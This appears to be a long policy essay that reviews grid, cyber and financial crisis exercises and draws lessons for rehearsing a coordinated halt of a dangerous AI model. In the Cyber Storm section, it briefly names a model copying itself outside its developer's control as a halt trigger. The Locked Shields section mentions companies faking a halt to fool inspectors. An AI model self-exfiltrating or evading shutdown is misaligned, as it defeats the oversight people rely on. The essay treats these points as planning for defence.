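Liberty Eclipse, an exercise funded by the US Department of Energy, lets American utilities practise on real equipment. A red team attacks an isolated power system on an island in New York, and the utilities' cyber and power staff must detect the attack and restore supply. Few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems, according to *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a conference talk from Idaho National Laboratory. Nozomi Networks reports that in October 2023 participants brought some of their own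 hardware and software, and that the red team explained afterwards what it had done. In past exercises, utilities have also practised restarting a dead grid and running part of it cut off from the rest.

One lesson of these exercises, according to the talk, is that teams can have good plans and still struggle to carry them out under pressure. Exercises on an isolated test system can show whether a team can restore equipment by hand. They provide much less evidence about whether dozens of control centres could keep a continental grid in balance, because the test system has few neighbouring operators to telephone and no electricity market to suspend.

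### Who would do the work

Manual operation needs many people. Suppose a utility wants one person at each of 40 substations around the clock. The utilities in FERC's study mostly planned on 12-hour shifts, which here would mean 560 shifts a week. If everyone works five shifts, or 60 hours, the utility needs 112 people. If each substation phones in every 15 minutes and a call takes two minutes, the control centre receives 320 minutes of calls an hour and needs at least six people just to answer the phone.

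Other staff would have to turn the calls into a usable picture of the grid. Some utilities assign "pinners", who mark the state of each line on a paper map with coloured pins. Other utilities have a communicator who organises the incoming readings, and engineers who type them into a grid model that works without live data. One utility hoped to update such a model every several hours, which would help greatly in planning the day but could miss an overload that developed in 20 minutes.

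Some of these people would be working outside their normal jobs. Utilities told FERC that they would send line-maintenance and construction staff to read substation meters, and one had found from a drill that these staff needed refresher training. Staff would also need food and somewhere to sleep, and many substations have no toilet. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours in a blackout, after which some sites would depend on generators and fuel deliveries. One utility warned that the fuel trucks might be stuck behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

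If manual operation lasted a month, staffing might be the hardest problem. NATF points out that the staff who would do the control systems' work by hand are also the ones who would repair those systems and deal with ordinary faults. It concludes that utilities could not sustain manual operation indefinitely and would eventually have to limit it to selected tasks. Power station staff would also need instructions for times when nobody can reach them. NERC's *Agenda* (2024) for a technical committee meeting that June included a guideline on running generating units during a complete loss of communications.

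### How much a discussion can establish

All eight utilities in FERC's study said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or an EMS, although more slowly. This finding rests largely on the utilities' own plans and explanations, and FERC had chosen utilities it regarded as competent. The utilities had trained operators to handle a loss of SCADA in normal conditions, but most had not included such a loss in their restoration drills.

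Restoring a grid is also a different job from running one that is still fully connected. Operators can manage the first small islands of restored customers with paper and telephones, but FERC found that they need more live data and analysis as the islands grow and join up. In GridEx VII, the operators would have started with everything connected, when that need is already high.

Executives at a tabletop exercise can discover that two companies are counting on the same contractors. They can also agree on a minimal set of data and pay for the links to carry it. But discussion alone won't show whether the readings would arrive in time or how many would be wrong.

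Utilities can run more practical tests without endangering the grid. FERC suggests running operators' training simulators with remote monitoring and control switched off, while support staff enter each manual step to see whether it would have worked. Utilities that had practised with paper forms for meter readings found that doing so improved the forms.

Neighbouring control centres could also calculate area control error from telephoned readings for a whole shift, while the normal systems continued to run the grid. Comparing the two sets of results would show how late the readings were, how often people made mistakes and how many of the resulting instructions would have made the imbalance worse. This would give the executives measurements of manual balancing in place of their assumptions, although a single shift would not show how tired everyone would be in the fourth week.

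## Cyber Storm and the coordination of a national cyber incident

Cyber Storm rehearses an attack on many industries at once. One attacker may hit a grocery chain, a hospital group and a state tax office on the same morning. Each of them normally deals with a different part of the US government, whereas the utilities in GridEx share a standards body and an information-sharing centre. Somebody has to notice that the incidents are connected and decide who will lead the response.

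### How CISA builds the exercise

Congress mandated the series, according to CISA. A defence law enacted on 1 January 2021 also required a National Cyber Exercise, and the 2022 edition was the first to fill that role, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

The first Cyber Storm, in February 2006, had about 500 players and cost $3 million, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Storm finds weaknesses* (2006). CISA (2020) counted about 2,000 players in the 2020 edition, and the number has stayed near that level. A CISA press release (2022) put the number of organisations in the next edition at about 200, or about ten people per organisation, compared with 74 in the latest GridEx. Ten people can test how a company manages an emergency, but not whether its whole workforce could keep working without computers.

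CISA usually concentrates each Cyber Storm exercise on a few industries. In 2020 it recruited 65 banks and other financial organisations, and in 2024 it chose food and agriculture as the lead sector and recruited 30 private organisations from it. The advantage of a lead sector is that many of the players depend on one another in real life, so a failure at one should affect the rest. In 2022, however, CISA accepted companies from any interested sector, which let experienced players return and brought in water utilities for the first time.

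A technical team designs one core attack, and groups of planners adapt it to each industry and then to each organisation. In 2020, organisations chose from eight versions. In one, a phishing email installed a bogus security certificate. In another, the attackers diverted a company's internet traffic through a hostile country.

The distributed play lasts three days. In 2022, about 60 representatives in a control cell in Washington, with some colleagues joining remotely, released more than 2,650 scripted injects, an average of about 13 per organisation. They improvised others in response to what players did, and updated imitation news and social media sites as the story developed.

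Participants play their real roles as far as possible. Federal agencies investigate and advise, while states activate their own response plans, which may include calling out the National Guard. In 2024, 11 foreign governments practised exchanging information with the United States. Intelligence agencies ran a classified companion exercise, Ice Storm, in 2020 and 2022. In 2022 they also passed unclassified extracts to players in the main exercise.

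### Who is supposed to lead

A presidential directive of July 2016 divides the federal response to a major cyberattack among three lead agencies. CISA leads assistance to victims, which includes advising them on repairs and finding others at risk. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Other agencies are responsible for particular industries, such as food, which the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration share.

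The December 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan describes how these agencies should work with one another and with companies. Two groups bring the agencies together. The Cyber Response Group is a standing policy forum run by the White House's National Security Council. It can recommend forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), a temporary team that coordinates the response to one incident and can include affected companies.

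A Cyber UCG is meant for "significant" incidents, which are likely to harm interests such as national security, the economy or public health. CISA scores an incident from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of factors such as the damage to services, the difficulty of recovery and other industries' dependence on the victim. The scores are grouped into colour-coded levels, of which orange (High) is the lowest that counts as significant, followed by red (Severe) and black (Emergency).

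A Cyber UCG gives its members no new powers. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act, but it has little power over private companies. In early 2024, for example, it gave those agencies about two days to disconnect vulnerable remote-access products made by Ivanti, but it could only recommend that private companies do the same. A 2022 law requires many companies to report serious incidents to CISA, but it doesn't let CISA order them to shut anything down.

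In an AI halt, CISA could perhaps order civilian agencies to stop using a model that threatened their security, but it could not order the developer to switch the model off or a cloud company to stop hosting it. A rehearsal based on Cyber Storm would need to include an official with that power, or test how many companies would comply with a request.

### Findings from 2006 to 2020

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the early editions of Cyber Storm and published its first report in September 2006. Nextgov's *Cyber Storm blasts interagency cybersecurity* (2006) listed eight problem areas. One was that players coped fairly well with single attacks but treated most incidents as separate events. Dillon (2006) quoted that passage to a mailing list of network operators in *Cyber Storm Findings*. DHS also found that people did not understand what would happen once the government activated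 its coordination groups, including how closely federal agencies would be involved. Paul Kurtz, who led a cyber security trade association, told Nextgov that the findings "affirm what many of us already knew was a problem".

In 2010, players tested an interim version of the national response plan. They thought the framework was sound but its procedures and roles needed work. Confusion was still widespread when about 1,200 people took part in the March 2016 exercise, according to DHS's *Cyber Storm V* (2016). Players disagreed about when the coordination groups should meet, who belonged to them and what they were for. Several members of one group were unsure whether it was valid because they did not know which national plan was in force.

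The 2016 scenario also included a trap for players who blocked traffic to the attackers' internet addresses, as they normally would. Many did, and the malware then disabled the infected machines. Planners of an AI halt exercise could include a similar trap, because abruptly switching off a model that controls equipment might also do damage.

The presidential directive came out in the same month as the 2016 report, and the new national plan followed in December. The exercise may have strengthened the case for the plan, but officials were presumably already drafting the directive. More than 1,000 players tested the plan in 2018, according to Federal News Network. Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS official, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) that the scenario involved "a common thing that everybody depends upon", and some states tested their election systems.

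The 2020 edition simulated attacks on the services that direct internet traffic and confirm that websites are genuine. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) describes a first meeting of senior officials to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but the exercise ended before they could hold another. CISA also planned a conference call to brief companies but never held it. Some players lost time because they did not know which agency or industry body should coordinate the response.

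MSSP Alert reported that Brian Harrell, a CISA official, nevertheless saw improvement since 2018. He may have been right, but the report contains no measurements to support a comparison, and both the players and the attack had changed.

### Cyber Storm VIII and its coordination group

The eighth edition took place in March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A fictional attacker called Network Controller exploited an undiscovered software flaw to enter both office networks and the networks that run industrial equipment. The attacker got into offices through employees' home networks. Some industrial networks had no internet connection, so the attacker tricked people into carrying the malware in on an engineer's laptop or a memory stick. The malware then spread quietly until a set time, when it locked the machines and the attacker demanded a ransom.

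Factories closed, water quality suffered, and trains and buses stopped running normally. Many victims managed the office and industrial incidents separately because their procedures treated the two as different kinds of emergency. Some found that the attacker had encrypted their backups too, and brought in lawyers and finance staff to discuss whether to pay the ransom.

For the first time in the series, events in the exercise led players to activate a Cyber UCG. Its members held several calls a day and briefed the real Cyber Response Group on the final day. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency also worked with agencies from Canada, Australia, Britain and New Zealand to write a joint warning with technical advice, which CISA then explained to companies in a conference call. The UCG and the conference call were clear advances on the 2020 exercise, which had run out of time.

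A month later, American agencies issued a real joint warning about attacks on industrial control devices. The practice may have helped, although these agencies had already written such warnings together.

A real coordination group was also operating during the exercise, but players did not test how it would coordinate with the simulated one. This gap would matter in an AI halt if the dangerous model were also carrying out cyberattacks. Two groups might then need the same officials and give the same cloud companies conflicting advice. For example, one might advise a company to preserve a machine as evidence while the other advised shutting it down.

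Companies in the exercise made limited use of the national plan. They pointed out that it was written before Congress created CISA in 2018 and said it did not fully explain how CISA and the FBI would divide their work. State governments used it more, often as a model for their own plans, but could not tell from it what federal help they would get.

The national council of industry information-sharing centres also had trouble with escalation. Analysts from different industries worked together, but nobody had defined when the council's leaders should hold coordination calls with CISA. The compressed timetable made this harder, since organisations normally work on a problem internally before contacting the government.

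Many players learned from the simulated news and social media how far the attack had spread. Some said their bosses would have reacted more slowly without this coverage. The coverage may have helped more than real news would, because its writers knew exactly what the attacker had done. In a real crisis, early reports would contain more mistakes, and responders who relied on them might link unrelated failures or miss the main attack.

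### Cyber Storm IX and the cloud

In the April 2024 exercise, a group called the NS9 Snakes exploited cloud services that customers had set up badly. Cloud companies protect the underlying machines, while customers are responsible for much of the rest, such as deciding which employees can open which files. The attackers took over customers' accounts by exploiting weak access controls and flaws in poorly written software. Food deliveries slowed and payment systems failed at grocery shops, according to HSToday.

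Staff from the cloud companies waited in the control cell to help, but CISA found they received far fewer questions than expected. Some customers may have had enough expertise of their own, and others had not yet traced the attack to the cloud when play ended. Several had bought their services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the cloud company. Most participants had never examined their service contracts in depth, so they did not know how quickly the provider had to help or what documents they needed to recover a locked account.

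Resellers could slow down an AI halt for the same reason. A hospital may use a note-taking program whose supplier gets its AI model through a cloud company. A notice from the model's developer would have to pass through the cloud company and then the supplier before the hospital knew what was about to stop.

Companies complained about having to report the same thing to several agencies. A state government could face even more duplication. If an attack hit its tax, health and transport departments, it might have to report separately to the Treasury, the federal health department, Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation. Players wanted a single place to report, and suggested that CISA run it and pass the information on.

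Players who reported incidents during the exercise wanted something in return, but they received no follow-up, and some did not know what the government would do with their information. Company lawyers had reason to delay reports because an admission could lead to lawsuits. The exercise left out the mandatory reporting rules under the 2022 law, which were not yet in force, so it cannot show how well those rules would work.

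Information also moved slowly in the other direction. Officials spent a long time choosing Traffic Light Protocol labels, which set how widely a document may be shared, even for material that was already public. CISA's foreign partners were unsure which of its offices to contact.

The federal agencies disagreed about how serious the attack was. CISA and its partners scored it orange. The Cyber Response Group recommended forming a Cyber UCG but thought an incident of this size should realistically be red. Either colour counted as significant, so the disagreement did not stop the response. Some important agencies gave no opinion on the score because they lacked staff for the exercise.

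The scoring method may be partly to blame. If 50 companies each have an incident that scores 60, the average is still 60, even though the country is in much worse trouble than if only one had been hit. The factors for wider effects correct this only if someone scores the campaign as a whole. Players had noticed this problem in 2020, when they thought the combined attacks deserved a higher score than the individual incidents.

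This scale would also be a poor trigger for an AI halt. It depends heavily on damage that has already happened, while officials might want to halt a model because of what it could do next. A halt plan would need its own threshold, based on evidence such as a model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control.

In the ninth edition, held in 2024, players activated the Cyber UCG only notionally and ran out of time to see what it would do. That exercise therefore provides less evidence than the eighth about whether federal coordination works. Companies still wanted to know what help they would receive once such a group existed.

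### Problems that came back

Several problems recur in reports many years apart. The changes in the last column followed the findings, but the exercises did not necessarily cause them.

| Problem | Editions | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that separate incidents belong to one attack | 2006, 2020, 2022 | Joint warning and call with companies during the 2022 edition |
| Knowing when coordination groups form and what they do | 2006, 2016, 2020, 2024 | National plan of 2016; working group in 2022, but only a notional one in 2024 |
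| Judging the severity of a widespread attack | 2016, 2020, 2024 | National severity scale in 2016, which players still found hard to apply |
| Knowing which agency to contact | 2020, 2022, 2024 | Draft revision of the national plan in December 2024 |
| Sharing sensitive information quickly | 2016, 2022, 2024 | Unclassified intelligence extracts during the 2022 edition |

The best evidence of improvement is that players in 2022 did things they had tried but failed to finish in 2020. CISA also points to the newer Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it and companies can exchange technical information early in an incident. The collaborative responds to the complaint about one-way reporting, although players were still making that complaint in 2024.

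The repeated findings are discouraging, but participants may still have improved. New companies join each time and may repeat mistakes that earlier players have corrected. CISA also changes the attack, so a team that handled ransomware well in 2022 could still struggle with cloud accounts in 2024. Confusion among federal agencies is harder to excuse, because most of the same agencies take part every time.

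Three days may be too short for some of these tests. Companies need time to find an attack, consult their lawyers and report it before the government can connect the cases and form a Cyber UCG. CISA could start one edition in the second week of a fictional attack, with the group already running. Players would not practice detecting the attack, but officials would have time to use the group.

### Cyber Storm X and a smaller CISA

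CISA announced the tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants, in a commentary by Jason Wells, a CISA section chief. Targeted News Service carried the commentary on 13 August. Wells mentioned AI risks among the threats to infrastructure but did not describe an AI element in the scenario. CISA has rehearsed AI incidents separately, in tabletop exercises.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of the tenth edition or after-action report on it, and it is unclear whether the exercise took place on schedule. CISA took about five months to publish its after-action reports on the 2022 and 2024 editions, so a report on an autumn exercise would normally appear in early or mid-2027.

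CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025. In September it also stopped funding the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, which in 2016 had passed exercise alerts to states that were not full players. There is no clear public evidence of how the cuts affected Cyber Storm. The planned number of participants is slightly below the 2,200 of 2024, but the new figure is a round number, so the difference may not reflect the cuts.

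The 2024 edition gives some reason for concern, because agencies were short of staff for the exercise even before the cuts. The FBI also played a smaller part than planned because it lacked resources. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. This may help information reach CISA's leaders sooner, but it cannot relieve staff shortages at other agencies.

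Departures could also undo some of what earlier exercises achieved. In 2024, state governments preferred to work with people they already knew at CISA's regional offices, and companies were quicker to share information with someone they trusted. When those employees leave, their replacements have to rebuild those relationships.

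## Locked Shields and the live defence of a simulated country

Locked Shields players have to keep computers running while a red team breaks into them, whereas Cyber Storm players only hear about an attack. The CCDCOE, a research and training centre in Tallinn, runs Locked Shields each spring. It works with NATO but is outside NATO's military command.

The organisers score almost everything the teams do, so Locked Shields produces measurements that a discussion-based exercise cannot. But the scoring discourages teams from switching systems off to protect them, so planners of an AI halt exercise would have to change it.

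### A copy of a country for every team

In the scenario, Berylia, a fictional island country in the North Atlantic, is under attack from its neighbour Crimsonia. The adversary in GridEx VIII had the same name. Each group of defenders, or Blue Team, plays a rapid-reaction force that has come to help. The organisers give each team its own copy of Berylia's systems, which it accesses from its home country.

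In 2018, each copy had 140 machines running 1,425 services, according to *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019). The copies included Windows and Linux computers, industrial controllers, flight controllers and mobile network equipment. Recent editions have also included 5G networks, satellite links and the systems armies use to manage a battle.

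The defending teams have one day to explore the network and two days to defend it. A Red Team attacks, a Green Team maintains the network, a Yellow Team assesses the defenders' reports, and a White Team acts as the control cell. Some White Team members play Berylia's office workers, who complain when they can't do their jobs. If the attackers want one of these workers to open a malicious file, they ask. The scenario assumes that the trick succeeded, so the exercise does not test whether staff would fall for it.

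If an attack disables a power station, a team's technicians try to restart it while its lawyers assess whether the attack broke international law. Meanwhile, its press officers answer a journalist asking who is responsible, and its leaders write a situation report for a command centre. Some teams' networks are also connected, so a team that blocks too much traffic at its firewall could interrupt a neighbour's electricity supply.

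### From four nations to 41

SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that the first edition of Locked Shields, in 2010, had 60 participants from four nations. Some accounts treat the 2010 event as a separate exercise, Baltic Cyber Shield, and date Locked Shields from 2012. By 2022, according to The Stack's *Finland wins NATO cyber exercise Locked Shields* (2022), 24 teams of about 50 people were defending more than 5,500 virtual systems.

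More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in the April 2026 edition, in 16 teams, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). They faced about 8,000 attacks, or about 500 per team. If each day still had eight hours of play, as in 2018, each team faced a new attack about every two minutes. Participation was the same as in 2025, so growth may have levelled off. The number of teams has fallen since 2022 because countries increasingly combine into larger ones.

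The main addition in 2026 was an election system. This was a good test of judgement, because closing an online vote for an hour might do less harm than accepting votes that an attacker could change.

The centre listed the three leading teams in no particular order, but participants soon made the order public. Latvia and Singapore came first, ahead of a joint team from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026), by the Latvian telecoms company LMT. Sweden and France came third. The organisers had also tried to play down the competition in 2021 by withholding the general ranking, but most teams posted their totals in the group chat and worked it out.

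### How the organisers score a team

Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022) drew on their experience in the exercise to describe its scoring in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*. Technical work usually accounts for 65–75% of the score, and reporting, law and communication make up the rest. Keeping services running is worth as many points in total as resisting attacks. The organisers chose this balance because a team could otherwise protect its systems by taking them all offline. Mäses and colleagues found that overly protective defenders caused most of the downtime, since the Red Team usually left attacks on availability until the final stages.

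Graders mark written work from 0 to 12, and the organisers then convert the marks to points according to each task's importance. Keeping marks separate from points helps teams learn from the results. Under the earlier system, 1,600 points on one task could reflect a worse performance than 350 on another, if the first task was worth 3,200 points and the second 360.

A master's thesis, Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, published category scores from the 2024 edition. This table combines some of its smaller categories:

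| Category | What the organisers score | Average of 18 teams | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Automatic checks that services work | 15,420 | 16,463 |
| Usability | Whether simulated users can do their jobs | 8,667 | 10,371 |
| Attacks | Deductions for successful attacks | −8,938 | −4,658 |
| Forensics | Analysis of digital evidence | 7,608 | 8,518 |
| Reporting | Situation reports and threat intelligence | 14,251 | 13,989 |
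| Law | Legal analysis | 12,226 | 14,478 |
| Communication | Handling of the media and public | 5,192 | 4,667 |
| Total | Includes small bonuses and penalties | 54,246 | 63,053 |

The weights can't be worked out from these results because the maximum for each category is not public. The approximate weights for 2022 are public, and so is the 2018 maximum for availability, which was 20,000 points, or about a third of all the points a team could earn. The weights for 2025 and 2026 do not appear to be public.

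The organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Early editions also gave teams extra points for helping one another, but the organisers struggled to measure cooperation and to reconcile it with the competition, as Max Smeets and Brita Achberger explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*. A team that warns a rival about an attack may help the rival overtake it. A small bonus might not make up for that risk, while a large one could encourage teams to send each other useless warnings. The centre has not explained publicly how the new system avoids these problems.

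### When disconnecting pays

The availability formula that the organisers used until 2021 shows what a team risks by taking a service offline:

Points = W × W^(U − 1)

W is the most points a service can earn, and U is its uptime, the fraction of the game that it works. A service worth 1,000 points therefore earns only about 501 if it is up 90% of the time. Pihelgas justified this harsh penalty by noting that organisations commonly expect at least 99.9% uptime from working systems.

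The game lasts 16 hours. Suppose a team sees an attack coming against a service worth 1,000 points. If the attack succeeds, the team will lose 700 points, a figure invented for this example, but the service will keep running.

| What the team does | Uptime | Points for the service | Deduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays connected and stops the attack | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Disconnects for 96 minutes until the danger passes | 90% | 501 | 0 | 501 |
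| Stays connected and fails to stop the attack | 100% | 1,000 | −700 | 300 |
| Disconnects for eight hours | 50% | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Disconnecting for 96 minutes is better than suffering the attack but much worse than stopping it. It is worthwhile only if the team thinks the attack has more than a 71% chance of succeeding. Disconnecting for eight hours is worse than letting the attackers in. In practice, the team would also lose usability points for either disconnection, because the simulated users would complain.

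The formula also gave teams that were already doing badly little reason to repair a service that had been off for the whole first day, because keeping it running throughout the second could earn them only about 31 more points.

In 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve meant to reflect users' patience. Users may tolerate a short outage, then quickly become frustrated, and eventually stop caring whether the service works 5% or 10% of the time. The new curve should reduce the penalty for a brief disconnection. Mäses and colleagues acknowledged that more research was needed to show whether real users behave this way.

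For an AI halt, planners could score the specified models on how quickly and completely they stopped, and use ordinary availability scores for everything else. A hospital would then lose points if its patient records went down along with its AI model.

### Catching teams that fake a working service

In 2018, the organisers' server checked every service at least once a minute, making about 34 million checks over the two days. It did not rely on teams' own reports, which the teams could have forged. Some teams still cheated by setting up dummy programs that answered the server's requests, or by replacing a working website with static pages that looked the same.

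Pihelgas and his colleagues responded with scripts that behaved like customers, logging in to an online shop and putting items in a basket. They also changed many of the checking server's addresses every 5 to 10 minutes, varied the time between checks and disguised the requests as coming from an ordinary web browser. Otherwise, a defending team could have recognised the server, let it in and blocked everyone else, including the attackers. Human testers also ran checks.

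Inspectors enforcing an AI halt could face the same trick in reverse, with a company showing them an error message while still serving the model to favoured customers. Unannounced requests from ordinary customer accounts would help catch this, but they would not reveal a model the company was running only for its own staff.

### What distinguished the better teams

Mäses and colleagues compared three teams with similar total scores. Two kept their services running well but let more attacks through. The third resisted attacks much better but had less uptime, probably because of its own defensive measures. It is therefore hard to tell from a total score how a team would behave in a crisis.

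Tammsoo wanted to interview all 18 teams from 2024, but few responded. He analysed seven interviews with members of four teams, conducted about nine months after the exercise, and compared them with the official scores. The two teams that had set out mainly to win scored about 63,100 and 62,500. The two that had put training first scored about 55,100 and 54,000, close to the average.

The more competitive teams had rehearsed thoroughly. The winner held two large internal exercises, one of which included its lawyers and other non-technical staff. Size seems to have mattered less, since a team of 118 scored only about 1,000 points fewer than a team of 240. But with only four teams, the effect of rehearsal is hard to separate from that of experience or talent.

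The interviews also explain some of the numbers. The team of 118 isolated its web applications to stop intruders from getting further into the network. It did not try to fix every flaw, reasoning that fixing 19 out of 20 would be useless against attackers who knew about all of them. Its availability score was almost as high as the winner's, but attackers could still deface its websites and steal data. Another team wrote a script to block attacks on users' computers but never ran it because of a misunderstanding.

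Legal work had a large effect on the ranking. The winner finished 9,050 points ahead of the team of 118, and law accounted for 4,967 points of that lead. The winner beat the other competitive team by 526 points overall but by 2,320 in law, so it would have finished behind that team without the law scores. Giving law this much weight is reasonable in an exercise that covers a whole national crisis, but a government would be wrong to treat the ranking as a measure of technical defence.

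Chance also affects the results, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Mäses and colleagues considered it impossible for the attackers to treat every team equally, although the organisers hold workshops to reduce the differences.

### Real skill or exam technique

Participants often say the exercise makes them better at their jobs. One told RIPE Labs that taking part twice had been "excellent training" and introduced him to people from sectors with different infrastructure. In the centre's 2022 survey, 93% of respondents said they would recommend the exercise to colleagues, but only about 10% of Blue Team members replied, and those who enjoyed the exercise may have been more likely to respond.

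The exercise can also teach teams how to score points. NATO's own team began working with its partners from Norway and Iceland in September 2025, seven months before two days of play, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. One of the teams in Tammsoo's study reused automation scripts from earlier years and planned its first hour in detail. Such a plan is very useful when teams know when the attack will start. A member of the winning team said the reports that graders wanted differed from those used in real operations.

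Defenders may also spend the exercise protecting systems they never see at work. This is realistic for a rapid-reaction team, which has to help others defend unfamiliar networks, but less so for a utility's own engineers, whose main advantage in a real attack is knowing their equipment. NATO's separate Cyber Coalition exercise has moved away from fictional countries. In its latest edition, more than 1,800 participants practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

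The pace is artificial too. Smeets and Achberger note that real attackers may wait months between entering a network and doing damage. A NATO official cited in the Financial Times report said preparations for the December 2025 attack on Polish energy facilities began about nine months beforehand. Two days of constant attacks give teams little practice at noticing a quiet intruder.

The practice probably improves skills that carry over to other networks, such as dividing up work, passing on warnings and deciding what to repair first. The unused script is an example, because the same misunderstanding could happen in a real emergency. But the evidence is weak. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that covered both Locked Shields and its sister exercise Crossed Swords, says evidence of learning from such events is often anecdotal. Mäses and colleagues had limited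 access to the teams, so they could not test people before and after the exercise.

More direct measurements are possible. In *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges*, Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi (2023) proposed comparing the attackers' account of each attack with the defenders'. The comparison would show whether the defenders had identified the attackers' methods and chosen a suitable response, and how closely the two sides agreed on when the attack began. A few months later, organisers could repeat these measurements on an unfamiliar network, testing both the participants and colleagues who had not taken part. If the participants did better than their colleagues, that would be fairly good evidence that they had learned skills that apply outside the exercise.

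### AI joins both sides

In 2024, a member of the winning team was already using a language model to write quick replies to users' complaints. By 2026, language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for attackers and defenders alike, a CCDCOE representative told Janes, as Rozouvan reported. The representative called this the most novel lesson of the exercise.

The centre has experimented more openly with AI in Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise that trains military staff and specialists in offensive and defensive operations. In 2025, participants planned operations first without AI and then with it, using openly available models on the organisers' own server. The exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky (2025), reported in their presentation *Exercise Crossed Swords* that AI could produce in seconds what would have taken people several hours, although experts still had to check it for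 errors and gaps. This comparison may overstate the benefit of AI, because the planners already knew the scenario when they started using it.

According to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026), the next edition ran from 2 to 6 November 2026, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the exercise introduced OpenAI's Daybreak and AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. There appear to be no public results yet comparing the agents with human operators.

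Agents will make future scores harder to interpret, since a team could rise in the ranking because it had bought a better model. Organisers could also use them to measure how much an AI halt would weaken defenders. They could withdraw one team's agents for one phase of the attacks and compare its performance with that of similar teams that kept theirs. They should run the test twice, letting the attackers keep their agents only the second time. The second test may be more realistic, because a halt could stop a commercial model that defenders rent but might not stop an open model running on an attacker's own server.

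## Closing and restarting the financial sector in Quantum Dawn and SIMEX

The organisers of Locked Shields penalise teams that switch services off, but in finance a deliberate stop is an ordinary safety measure. Stock exchanges close every evening and also stop during the day if prices fall too fast. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These rules stopped trading four times in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges had agreed on the thresholds in advance, so nobody had to argue about whether the falls were serious enough.

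Governments can also order longer closures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend all trading on a stock exchange for up to 90 days if the president does not object. A 1971 law lets the British Treasury suspend financial dealings in the national interest. Cyber Storm has no equivalent arrangement suited to an AI halt.

Closing the stock market is much easier than closing the whole financial sector. People can wait a few days to sell shares, but they need the payment system to receive their wages and buy food.

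### How firms decided in SIMEX 2018

The Bank of England's report on SIMEX 2018 gives the fullest public account of how British firms make decisions together in these exercises. On 9 November 2018, 29 of the most important banks and market infrastructures (shared services such as clearing houses and payment systems) faced a simulated cyberattack that intensified through the day. Players joined remotely and used conference calls to compare damage and discuss options. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019), they also rehearsed the work of the Cross Market Business Continuity Group, an executive group that the Bank chairs and the financial authorities use to deal with firms.

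Executives coordinated well, but operational coordination needed improvement. The Bank promised to review the sector's response plan and bring in a centre that shares technical information about cyberattacks.

The most useful finding for an AI halt is that firms differed greatly in their willingness to suspend services when they doubted the integrity of their systems. Suppose two banks suspect that an attacker has changed some account balances. One stops all payments, so its customers can't pay their rent and other banks don't receive money they expected. The other keeps paying while it investigates, and may send out money based on false balances. Each choice is defensible for the bank, but together they leave the sector partly closed, with no agreement on which records to trust. The Bank of England said future work would produce industry guidelines on controlled suspension. An order to halt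 an AI model would also have to define what counts as stopping, or companies would interpret it differently too.

After the live day, firms wrote down how they would respond if a globally important bank had a long outage. They found they could do little to help its customers, because banks store their data in different ways. The Bank of England planned a technical study of the problem, then a playbook for coordinating such help.

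Public communication went better. Firms produced agreed public statements in under an hour, and the Bank credited improvements made since the 2016 exercise.

### The total shutdown in SIMEX 24

Fifty regulated firms took part in the Bank of England's two-day SIMEX exercise in 2022. The 2024 exercise had a more drastic scenario, a total shutdown and restart. The standing group behind these exercises is the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The Bank of England established it in 2015, and it includes the industry's trade body, UK Finance. Between exercises, CMORG looks for risks that threaten the whole sector and develops shared ways to deal with them.

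CMORG also oversees the Sector Response Framework, which SIMEX 24 exercised. UK Finance (2024) describes the framework as a set of response groups, crisis committees for the market infrastructures, and contingency plans. A public summary, issued a month before the exercise, explains what each main group does, who can join and what triggers escalation. Cyber Storm players often lacked comparable information about American coordination groups. Fuller descriptions are available only to people in the industry, and firms' use of CMORG's tools is voluntary, according to UK Finance. In a real shutdown, the framework would therefore help firms reach a joint decision but could not compel a firm that disagreed to follow it.

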